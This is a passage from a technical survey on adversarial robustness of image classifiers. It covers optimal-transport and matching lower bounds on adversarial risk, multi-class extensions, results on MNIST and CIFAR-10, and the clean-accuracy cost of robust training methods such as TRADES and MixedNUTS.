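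Two such images are in conflict. One image may conflict with many others, so there can be far more conflicts than unavoidable errors. To count the errors, take a matching, which is a set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each matched pair, and these errors are all on different images. If each class has k images and the largest matching has m pairs, every classifier therefore fails on at least m of the 2k images.

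Suppose there are three cats, C1 to C3, and three dogs, D1 to D3. C1 conflicts with D1 and D2, while C2 and C3 conflict only with D2. The largest matching has two pairs, for instance C1 with D1 and C2 with D2. C3 can't be paired because its only conflict is with D2, which is already taken. Any classifier therefore makes errors on at least two of the six images, which is an adversarial risk of at least 33%.

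A classifier can also achieve this figure. It gives up on C1 and D2, which between them take part in all four conflicts. It then answers "cat" everywhere within ε of C2 and C3, and "dog" everywhere within ε of D1 and D3. These regions don't overlap, so it labels the four remaining images correctly under every allowed perturbation. For two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that giving up m images is always enough to remove every conflict. The lowest achievable risk is therefore exactly

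$$R^*_\varepsilon = \frac{m}{2k}$$

Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general version using optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs nothing if they are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise. If C_ε is the lowest possible average cost, then

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \frac{1 - C_\varepsilon}{2}$$

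In the example, moving two of the three cats has a cost of 0 and moving the third has a cost of 1, so C_ε is 1/3 and the risk is again 1/3.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of the same formula. At a budget of zero, the formula gives the lowest possible ordinary error rate. The risk reaches its maximum of 50% when every image can be paired with one from the other class within 2ε, and no strategy is then better than guessing. The formula applies to the usual definition of adversarial risk. Under the error-region definition, as Pydi and Jog note, the correct labelling has no risk at any budget, so the lowest achievable risk would always be zero.

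### Results for two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. These are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10 if the numbering starts at 0 as in the dataset's files. For each dataset, they calculated the distances between all four million pairs of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs at most 2ε apart, and ran a standard matching algorithm. They also trained a network on the same two classes with adversarial training and attacked it with PGD.

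Pydi and Jog did the same calculation for classes 3 and 5, which on CIFAR-10 are cats and dogs. The table gives the ℓ∞ results. If the lowest achievable risk is zero at a budget of ε, no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, so the results also measure how well separated the classes are.

| Images | Lowest achievable risk | Implied distance between the closest images of different classes |
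|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | almost always 0 below a budget of 0.5 | close to 1 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | 0 up to 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 0 up to 40/255 | at least 80/255, or 0.31 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an adversary can make two images identical only if they are within 16/255 of each other. The closest cat and dog images were at least five times that far apart. On MNIST, the lowest possible adversarial risk jumps to 50% at a budget of 0.5, because the adversary can then turn every digit into the same grey image.

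These zeros may not be exact. One conflict among 2,000 images per class would give a risk of 1/4,000, or 0.025%, which would look like zero on a graph. Both papers report that other pairs of classes gave similar results, but neither shows those results.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that under ℓ2 attacks, the trained networks had a higher risk than the lowest achievable one, and that the difference grew with the attack budget. Above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training no longer converged. Bhagoji and colleagues believe that much of the perturbed data lies close to the decision boundary at these budgets.

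On MNIST, conflicts between images could be part of the reason. In Ding and colleagues' figures, the digits closest to another class are on average about 7.3 away from it, so a typical one would be in conflict at a budget of about 3.7. On CIFAR-10, conflicts are a much less likely cause. Pydi and Jog found a lowest achievable risk of zero for cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice the budget at which training failed on cats and horses. Unless horses are much closer to cats than dogs are, almost all of the cat and horse images had a robust labelling that training did not find.

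The ℓ2 budget needed to raise the lowest achievable risk to 50% is also much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated than the MNIST classes, although trained networks are much less robust on CIFAR-10. The distance between classes is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a dataset is for a network.

### Adding noise to the images

Pydi and Jog consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier for photographs in general under very strong perturbations, and suggest that the lowest achievable risk could be above zero for the distribution the images come from. They therefore replaced each image with a distribution of noisy copies, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and calculated a lower bound on any classifier's risk in separating the two resulting classes. With σ set to half the average distance between images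 of the two classes, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 is 25%, compared with zero without noise.

Their method first matches the images of the two classes, and then treats each matched pair as two overlapping Gaussian clouds. If the centres are a distance D apart, the best classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, and the adversary moves each noisy copy towards it by ε. By the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for Gaussian data, the risk is

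$$R = \Phi\left(-\frac{D/2 - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a pair at the average distance, σ equals D/2. The risk is then Φ(−1), or 16%, even without an adversary, so the noise probably accounts for most of the 25%.

The noise is also far stronger than the noise used in practice. If every matched pair were at the average distance, a risk of 25% at ε = 3 would imply a σ of about 9.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Randomised smoothing typically uses 0.25 or 0.5. The 25% limit applies to accuracy on the noisy copies, although Pydi and Jog present it as a limit on any algorithm trained with this noise. A classifier trained on those copies could still do better on the original photographs.

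### Conflicts among three or more classes

The matching argument covers only two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any number of classes. With three classes, the lowest possible risk depends on whether the adversary can move three images to a single point or only two at a time.

Suppose three images, each from a different class, form an equilateral triangle with sides of ℓ2 length 1. The table shows how the lowest achievable risk depends on the budget.

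| ℓ2 budget | Images that can reach the same point | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 |
| from 0.5 to just below 0.577 | any two, but not all three | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | all three | 2/3 |

In the middle row, wherever the adversary can move two of the images to the same point, the best classifier chooses between their labels with equal probability, so it labels every image correctly half the time. A classifier without randomness would have to get two of the three images wrong, for a risk of 2/3. In the bottom row, the adversary can move all three images to the centre of the triangle. The probabilities of the three labels add up to at most 1 there, so even a randomized classifier's average accuracy cannot exceed 1/3.

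Dai and colleagues turn this into a calculation for any set of n images. Let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier labels image i correctly under the worst perturbation. If several images of different classes can reach the same point, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the label probabilities at that point do. The lowest achievable risk is

$$R^*_\varepsilon = 1 - \max_{q\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S} q_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every conflicting set } S$$

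A single image also counts as a set, so each qᵢ is at most 1. Dai and colleagues prove that any values satisfying these conditions belong to some classifier, so the result is exact. The calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and for two classes it gives the same answer as the matching.

### Leaving out the larger conflicts

The exact calculation has too many conditions to be practical. With 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, about 10³⁷ sets of images could be in conflict. Dai and colleagues therefore leave out every conflict among more than two, three or four images. Removing conditions can only raise the maximum and lower the calculated risk, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the risk of every classifier. In the bottom row of the table, keeping only the conflicts between two images would give 1/2 instead of 2/3.

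They also describe truncation as giving the classifier a hint. For each image, the classifier receives a short list of labels, such as "cat or dog", that includes the correct one. The adversary chooses the other labels on the list, but even an unhelpful hint cannot make the best classifier worse.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, prove a limit on the error from counting only conflicts between two images. The error is at most half the total weight of the points where the best attack brings three classes together, plus the full weight of those where it brings four together, and so on. In the triangle, each image has a weight of 1/3, and all three meet at one point of weight 1/3. Half of that is 1/6, exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

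Truncation is likely to lose more in the ℓ∞ norm than in ℓ2. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a group of images can all reach the same point if no two of them differ by more than 2ε in any pixel value, which is true whenever every two of the images conflict. Three images that conflict in pairs therefore always have a three-way conflict as well, so the middle row of the table cannot occur. García Trillos and colleagues found larger truncation errors for ℓ∞.

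To check how much they were missing, Dai and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. If no two images in a group conflict, a classifier can label the whole group robustly, so the images outside it are the only necessary errors. Finding the largest such group is too slow, but the Caro–Wei theorem guarantees one with at least

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i + 1}$$

images, where dᵢ is the number of images that conflict with image i. Suppose that among ten images there is only one conflict, between two of them. The formula gives 8 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 9, so one error is enough. Dai and colleagues used a weighted version of the theorem.

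A faster method combines the results for pairs of classes. If the lowest achievable risk were 20% for cats against dogs and zero for every other pair, the bound over all ten equally common classes would be 4%, because cats and dogs make up a fifth of the images. Dai and colleagues found this bound much looser than the one from truncation, because the adversary must choose the pair of classes before seeing the image.

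### Results for three to ten classes

García Trillos and colleagues used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Including three-way conflicts made almost no difference as long as the lowest achievable risk was below 30%. They also tested four classes with 50 images each, which is small enough for an exact calculation. In almost all cases, counting only conflicts between two images gave the exact result up to a risk of about 30%.

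Researchers have suggested using lower bounds on adversarial risk to choose a perturbation budget for training without training many networks. They consider a lowest achievable risk of 20% a sign that the budget is too large. This could rule out extreme budgets but would be less useful for choosing between 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because the published calculations for pairs of classes give a lowest risk of zero at both.

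Dai and colleagues calculated ℓ2 bounds for all ten classes from the full training sets. At small budgets, the bounds based on conflicts among up to two, three and four images were nearly the same, and the Caro–Wei upper bound was close to them. The upper bound rose sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the lowest achievable risk is much less certain above these budgets.

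At an ℓ2 budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had three million three-way conflicts and ten million four-way ones, but including them did not change the bound. This is possible because a few images can produce an enormous number of conflicts. If 30 images from each class could all reach the same point, perhaps because they have very little contrast, these 300 images would produce 3.24 million three-way conflicts while making up only 0.6% of the training set.

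The table compares the lowest achievable risk with the risks of the best certified networks that Dai and colleagues found on a leaderboard. All risks are in per cent.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Lowest achievable risk on the training images | Risk of the best certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80 |

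The comparison probably exaggerates how much better a network could do. A certified network's risk is normally measured on test images, which are harder than the training images used for the bound. The listed risk is also usually a proven upper limit, so the true risk may be lower.

The experiments with three classes are a fairer comparison because they concern how well networks fit the training data. Dai and colleagues used 1,000 images per class of the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST and of airplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They trained networks with TRADES and attacked them with Auto-PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network's risk was about 60% at a budget where the lowest achievable risk was close to zero. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a risk of 67%. Larger networks helped only slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones.

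Dai and colleagues report that the adversarial risk of trained networks exceeds the lowest achievable risk by much more than in earlier work with two classes. Three-way conflicts cannot explain this, because they affected the result only once the lowest achievable risk was above 40%. The cause could be the training method or the limits of the network design. The bound allows any classifier, including ones that no network of practical size could represent.

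### Limits from high-dimensional geometry

Another approach is to assume that the classifier makes some ordinary errors and work out how easily an adversary can reach them. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 784 zeros and ones, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The number of ones in a string averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. The errors are hardest to reach if they are the strings with the most ones, which here means more than about 425. Even then, an adversary can reach an error from half of all strings by flipping 33 bits, and from 99% of them by flipping 65.

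This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that contains even a small share of the total probability. Diochnos and colleagues studied this effect for random bit strings. Pydi and Jog cite similar results for points on a high-dimensional sphere and for data drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the bounds from this approach do not cover classifiers without ordinary errors and apply only above a critical budget. The matching bound has neither limitation. Digits and photographs are very different from random strings, so the figure of 65 flips does not apply to MNIST. A limit for real images would require estimating how concentrated their distribution is.

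### From the training images to new ones

If the lowest achievable risk is zero, a robust labelling of the sampled images exists. The classifier in the proof memorises these images. It assigns the correct label to every point within ε of each training image and can assign any label elsewhere. A new photograph usually falls outside all of these regions, so the proof does not determine how it should be labelled.

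The lowest achievable risk on a sample depends only on the images' labels and the distances between images, so it doesn't show whether the labels follow a pattern that a classifier could learn. For example, if a coin toss decided whether each of a set of well-separated photographs was labeled "cat" or "dog", no two images would be close enough to conflict, and the lowest achievable risk on the sample would be zero. But no classifier could do better than 50% on new images labeled the same way.

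Results from a sample are also too low on average. The classifier with the lowest risk for the whole distribution has, on average, that same risk on a random sample, and the calculation chooses the best classifier for the sample, so its result is at least as low. Adding images makes close pairs more likely. The 1,000 images that García Trillos and colleagues took from CIFAR-10 contain 450,000 pairs from different classes, but the full training set contains more than 1.1 billion. The distribution the photographs come from could contain many more conflicts than either.

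There is some evidence that classes conflict at the customary budget of 8/255. In the human check by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks of that size made some test images resemble another class. If ordinary photographs of that other class can look like these altered images, the two classes conflict, even though the training set contains no conflicting pair of images.

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take too many examples or too much computation. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds with unknown centres and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. For images with d values, the number of training examples needed for a robust classifier is roughly proportional to ε²d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling ε therefore takes about four times as many examples, and so does going from the 784 values of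 an MNIST image to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. Bhagoji and colleagues also cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, for some classification tasks, no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn a robust classifier.

The networks of Dai and colleagues failed on their own training data, which difficulty with new images cannot explain. That data contained few conflicts, so a much better fit was possible, and the failure came from the networks or their training.

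The lowest achievable risk for new CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 is uncertain. It cannot be higher than the risk of any existing classifier. The best certified network limits it to at most about 58%, and attacks on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that it is at most about 26%. The matching results do not establish a lower bound above zero.

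## How much clean accuracy robust classifiers lose, and why

A robust classifier usually makes more mistakes than a standard one on images that have not been attacked, which are most of the images a classifier receives in ordinary use. How much accuracy it loses depends on which standard model it is compared with.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

Bunzel calculated how much clean accuracy every robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses compared with several references. Most references come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The others are standard networks with the same architecture as the robust network or a similar one. The table gives the average drops in percentage points.

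| Standard reference | ℓ∞ 8/255 (98 networks) | ℓ2 0.5 (20 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model, 99.50% | 12.01 | 7.71 |
| Median standard model, 98.90% | 11.41 | 7.11 |
| Best up to the robust network's year | 11.92 | 7.70 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.59 (96 networks) | 3.50 |
| Same architecture only | 7.92 (41 networks) | 4.04 (9 networks) |

The average ℓ∞-robust network mislabels 12.5% of unmodified test images, about 25 times as many as the best standard model, which mislabels 0.5%. More than a third of this 12-point gap disappears when the architectures are matched, because that part comes from comparing older or smaller robust networks with the best image classifiers available.

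The ten most robust ℓ∞ networks lose on average only 5.85 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with the best standard model. Across the whole leaderboard, networks with high robust accuracy also tend to have high clean accuracy, because larger networks and more training data improve both. The conflict between the two is visible only when network size and training data are held fixed. Average clean accuracy rose from 84.56% for the networks of 2020 to 93.16% for those of 2023, then fell to 91.42% in 2024.

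More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches in the matched comparison are approximate, because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture. Bunzel compares the WideResNet-70-16, which many of the most robust networks use, with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8 that reaches 95.34%. A standard WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better, so this match may understate the loss of accuracy. Approximate matches also produce the few cases in which robust networks seem to lose no accuracy. Two ℓ2 networks score 0.17 and 0.40 points above their approximate matches, but every network with an exact match scores below it, by at least 0.84 points for ℓ2 and 2.18 for ℓ∞.

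The training data also differ. About a quarter of the ℓ∞ networks used additional data, and others used generated images. A standard network trained on the same images might also have improved.

The leaderboards behind the other references are incomplete. Bunzel's best standard accuracy for 2018 is 93.57%, although Mądry and colleagues had already reported 95.2% for their standard model. Some of Bunzel's captions also contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust ℓ∞ network on CIFAR-10, while the tables give an average of 87.49%. The tables match RobustBench, so the figures here come from the tables.

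### The cost on MNIST

Bunzel does not cover MNIST, but several papers compare standard and robust networks trained on it. The table gives the networks' clean accuracies in per cent for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Networks | Standard | Robust | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 99.2 | 98.8 | 0.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | 99.3 | 99.2 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training | 99.50 | 99.36 | 0.14 |
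| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES | 99.50 | 99.48 | 0.02 |

The last decrease in accuracy amounts to two test images. The standard error of an accuracy near 99.5% is about 0.07 points, so only the decrease in the first row is clearly different from zero. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 95.29% for a standard network, 85.49% after adversarial training and 84.92% with TRADES, which are drops of 9.80 and 10.37 points. An explanation of the drop therefore has to account for why it is so small on MNIST.

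### A conflict between the two goals

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the data itself can cause the loss of clean accuracy, in which case no amount of training would remove it. They construct a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of the average of 10,000 of them matches the label more than 99% of the time.

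An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that it correlates with the wrong label. The same budget hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs. Without an attack, the strong feature is misleading in 50 of them, and a classifier can get these right only by trusting the weak features instead. Under attack, the two kinds of feature disagree in 950 inputs, and now the strong feature is the one to trust. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart. If it has 99% clean accuracy, it makes at most 10 mistakes on the 50 misleading inputs, so it sides with the weak features in at least 80% of disagreements. Under attack it then fails on at least 80% of the 950. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound

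$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any classifier with a clean error of at most δ, where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. They also trained classifiers without adversarial training on a limited set of pixels, starting with the most informative. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

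### A worked example with Gaussian data

The Gaussian model of Bhagoji and colleagues shows how gradual the exchange can be. The two classes are equally common, and every feature has a variance of 1 and a mean that differs only in sign between the classes. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal here, with or without an adversary. For weights w and means μ, its error rates under an ℓ∞ budget of ε are

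$$\text{clean error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu}{\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{adversarial risk} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for randomised smoothing.

In a simple example, one feature has a mean of 1 and another 400 have a mean of 0.1. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean. Its clean score is √(1 + 400 × 0.01) = √5, or about 2.24, for an error of 1.3%. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can move each feature by that amount towards the other class, which lowers the score to 0.40 and raises the error to 34%.

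After the attack, the 400 weak features have a mean of zero in both classes. They no longer carry any information, but they still add noise, so the most robust classifier ignores them. The table shows the effect of reducing their weight relative to a weight of 1 on the strong feature.

| Weight on each weak feature | Clean error (%) | Adversarial risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (best on clean data) | 1.3 | 34.4 |
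| 0.05 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 0.02 | 4.7 | 20.2 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 18.9 |
| 0 (most robust) | 15.9 | 18.4 |

Halving the weight of the weak features lowers adversarial risk by eight points and clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The last step, reducing the weight from 0.01 to zero, lowers adversarial risk by half a point and clean accuracy by more than seven points. In this example, minimizing adversarial risk is a poor goal for anyone who also cares about clean accuracy.

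Clean accuracy and robustness conflict here because the adversary's norm doesn't match the shape of the data. With the same data and an ℓ2 adversary, the classifier that is best on clean images is also the most robust at every budget, because the noise is equally strong in all directions. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would raise that classifier's error from 1.3% to about 4%.

These models prove that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict, but photographs may not resemble the models. Zhang and colleagues give a third artificial example, which uses alternating segments, but its conflict disappears under Suggala and colleagues' definition of adversarial risk.

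### Too few training images

A robust classifier may also need more examples than a standard one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), studied two Gaussian classes with d features and chose the noise so that a single training example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the number of examples needed for robustness lies between

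$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however clever. With fewer examples, the expected adversarial risk is close to 50%, no better than guessing. By the upper limit, going from the 784 values of an MNIST image to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image would double the number of examples. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues has ε²d in place of ε²√d because they measure the budget in units of the noise, which grows with d in this model.

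With enough examples, the same averaging rule has an error of at most 1% even under attack. In this model, then, robustness requires more data but sacrifices hardly any clean accuracy, which is the opposite of what happens in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data whose features are all +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But if the inputs are thresholded first, which undoes the attack, one example is enough. This fits the very small loss of clean accuracy on MNIST.

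Their CIFAR-10 experiment points more directly to a shortage of data. A wide network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images was small. The CIFAR-10 network must also have classified nearly all its unmodified training images correctly, compared with about 87% of unmodified test images. Its clean errors therefore came mostly from failing to generalise to new images, and more training images could plausibly help.

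Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy eventually falls on the test images while still rising on the training images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) attributes much of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work to this effect. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.4% for TRADES under the same attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, early stopping lowered the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

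Stopping training early protects robust accuracy but gives up later gains in clean accuracy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that clean accuracy on the test images keeps improving after robust accuracy begins to fall. This fall, called robust overfitting, disappeared in the same paper when the training set included 500,000 additional images labeled by a classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues found a similar effect with 20 million generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The best version of the network appeared at the end of training with these images, but after fewer than 90 of 400 passes through the data without them.

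### When more data does not help

More data cannot remove a conflict that is built into the task, and according to Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*), it can even lower clean accuracy. They study a linear classifier on Gaussian data, where the size of each weight is limited and the loss is the negative of the average margin.

The classifier chooses the weight for each feature separately. Against an adversary with budget ε, a weight w on a feature with training average a contributes wa − ε|w| to the training objective, which the classifier maximizes. If a > ε, the classifier gives the feature as much weight as it can. If |a| < ε, any nonzero weight makes a negative contribution, so the classifier should ignore the feature.

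Suppose a feature has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the adversary's budget is 1.2. The feature is useful on clean data, but a robust classifier trained on unlimited data would ignore it because the adversary can overturn it. With little data, the training average often exceeds 1.2 in size by chance, so the classifier uses the feature, usually in the right direction. The probability of using it in the right direction minus the probability of using it in the wrong one is 32 percentage points with one training example and 41 with four, but only 16 with 100 and 2 with 400. Beyond the first few examples, more data makes the classifier worse on clean inputs because it ignores the feature more reliably.

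For a budget well below the mean, more data always lowers the clean loss. Min and colleagues also describe a middle case, where the budget is slightly below the mean and the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows. This result looks doubtful. When the true mean exceeds the budget, more examples make the training average steadily more likely to exceed it too and less likely to have the wrong sign. If the classifier ignores features inside the budget, as the calculation above requires, its expected clean loss should fall throughout.

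Their second model uses the ordinary 0-1 loss, and they prove that more data always hurts at large budgets. But when several decision boundaries are equally good, training in this model picks the one closest to zero. That happens to be the correct boundary, so the classifier is perfect before it has seen any data.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares robust and standard classifiers trained on the same examples, measuring clean loss by average margin rather than accuracy. If the adversary's budget exceeds the mean of every feature, the difference in clean loss grows with every added example. If the budget is smaller than the means, the difference first grows and later shrinks.

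CIFAR-10 seems to follow the second pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, because the perturbed images served as extra training examples. With more images, standard training reached higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, and the gap grew. Beyond the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 training set, the gap seems to shrink again. Gowal, Qin and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of a robust WideResNet-70-16 by 5.8 points by training on additional photographs, while a standard network that already reaches about 95% could gain at most about 5 points.

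A shortage of data probably explains much of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, but perhaps not all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images, and its clean accuracy is still 5.8 points below that of the best standard model. Generated images are imperfect, so this gap doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself.

### Faults in the training method

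If a classifier had zero adversarial risk, it would also make no clean errors, and robustness would not conflict with clean accuracy. Matching calculations suggest that such a classifier exists for the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, because images of different classes lie far enough apart. If the conflict is inherent, it must come from images outside the training set, which these calculations do not cover.

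There is also direct evidence that adversarial training sacrifices some clean accuracy for little or no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images closest to its decision boundary, those whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. When they reduced the perturbations of these images during training, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images severely damaged robustness. The usual method perturbs both groups equally, so it loses some clean accuracy to perturbations that barely improve robustness.

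### Adjusting the cost with TRADES

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up, most simply by setting the perturbation budget used in training. MadryLab's ResNet-50 networks lost 2.5, 4.4 and 13.6 points of clean accuracy when trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the budget alone and adjusts a weight in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

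f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term, which stands in for natural error, rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second, which stands in for boundary error, penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct. Setting β = 0 gives standard training. As β grows, the network approaches one that gives every image the same answer, which no adversary can change. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.

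The search for the perturbation differs slightly from the one in ordinary adversarial training. The second term is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction. The attack therefore starts with a tiny random change to the image.

The table shows the effect of β on small networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. Accuracies are in per cent, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

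| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost shrank as β increased, as in the Gaussian example. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 gained 4.4 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost, raising it from 1 to 2 gained 2.0, and raising it from 3 to 5 gained less than half a point. On MNIST, varying β over its whole range changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

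On a larger CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. A paper that reports only one value of β omits the other trade-offs its method allows.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Changing β requires training a new network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combine two finished networks, one standard and one robust. For each class i, the mixture averages their probabilities:

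$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{rob}}(x)$$

The robust network's weight α has to be at least one half. With a smaller weight, it could not correct the combined prediction when an adversary makes the standard network completely confident in a wrong class.

The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. When the robust network gets an unmodified image wrong, its low confidence lets the standard network correct it. Under attack, a confident robust network can overrule the standard one.

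In a mixture with α = 0.6, the robust network's probabilities have weight 0.6 and the standard network's have weight 0.4. This example assumes that the standard network always gives its predicted class a probability of 1. For an unmodified image of a cat, the standard network predicts cat, while the robust network gives 45% to dog and 40% to cat. The mixture gives cat 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and is correct. Suppose an attack makes the standard network predict dog. If the robust network gives cat 90% and dog 5%, the mixture gives cat 0.54 and dog 0.43 and is still correct. If the robust network gives cat 60% and dog 30%, the mixture gives cat 0.36 and dog 0.58, so the attack succeeds even though the robust network alone is correct.

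The mixed classifier always keeps the robust network's correct answer if that answer's lead over the second class exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is two thirds here. MixedNUTS therefore transforms the robust network's logits to enlarge the lead of confident answers relative to that of less confident ones. The transformation has three adjustable numbers and leaves both networks' weights unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reached 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues. The mixture thus gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robust accuracy. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-100, where Bai and colleagues report that MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust network and 0.87 points less robust accuracy.

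MixedNUTS's clean accuracy is 4.31 points below that of the best standard model. Bunzel reports a gap of 4.27 points for MixedNUTS, the smallest of any ℓ∞ network, but that figure corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23% and probably belongs to a related mixture.

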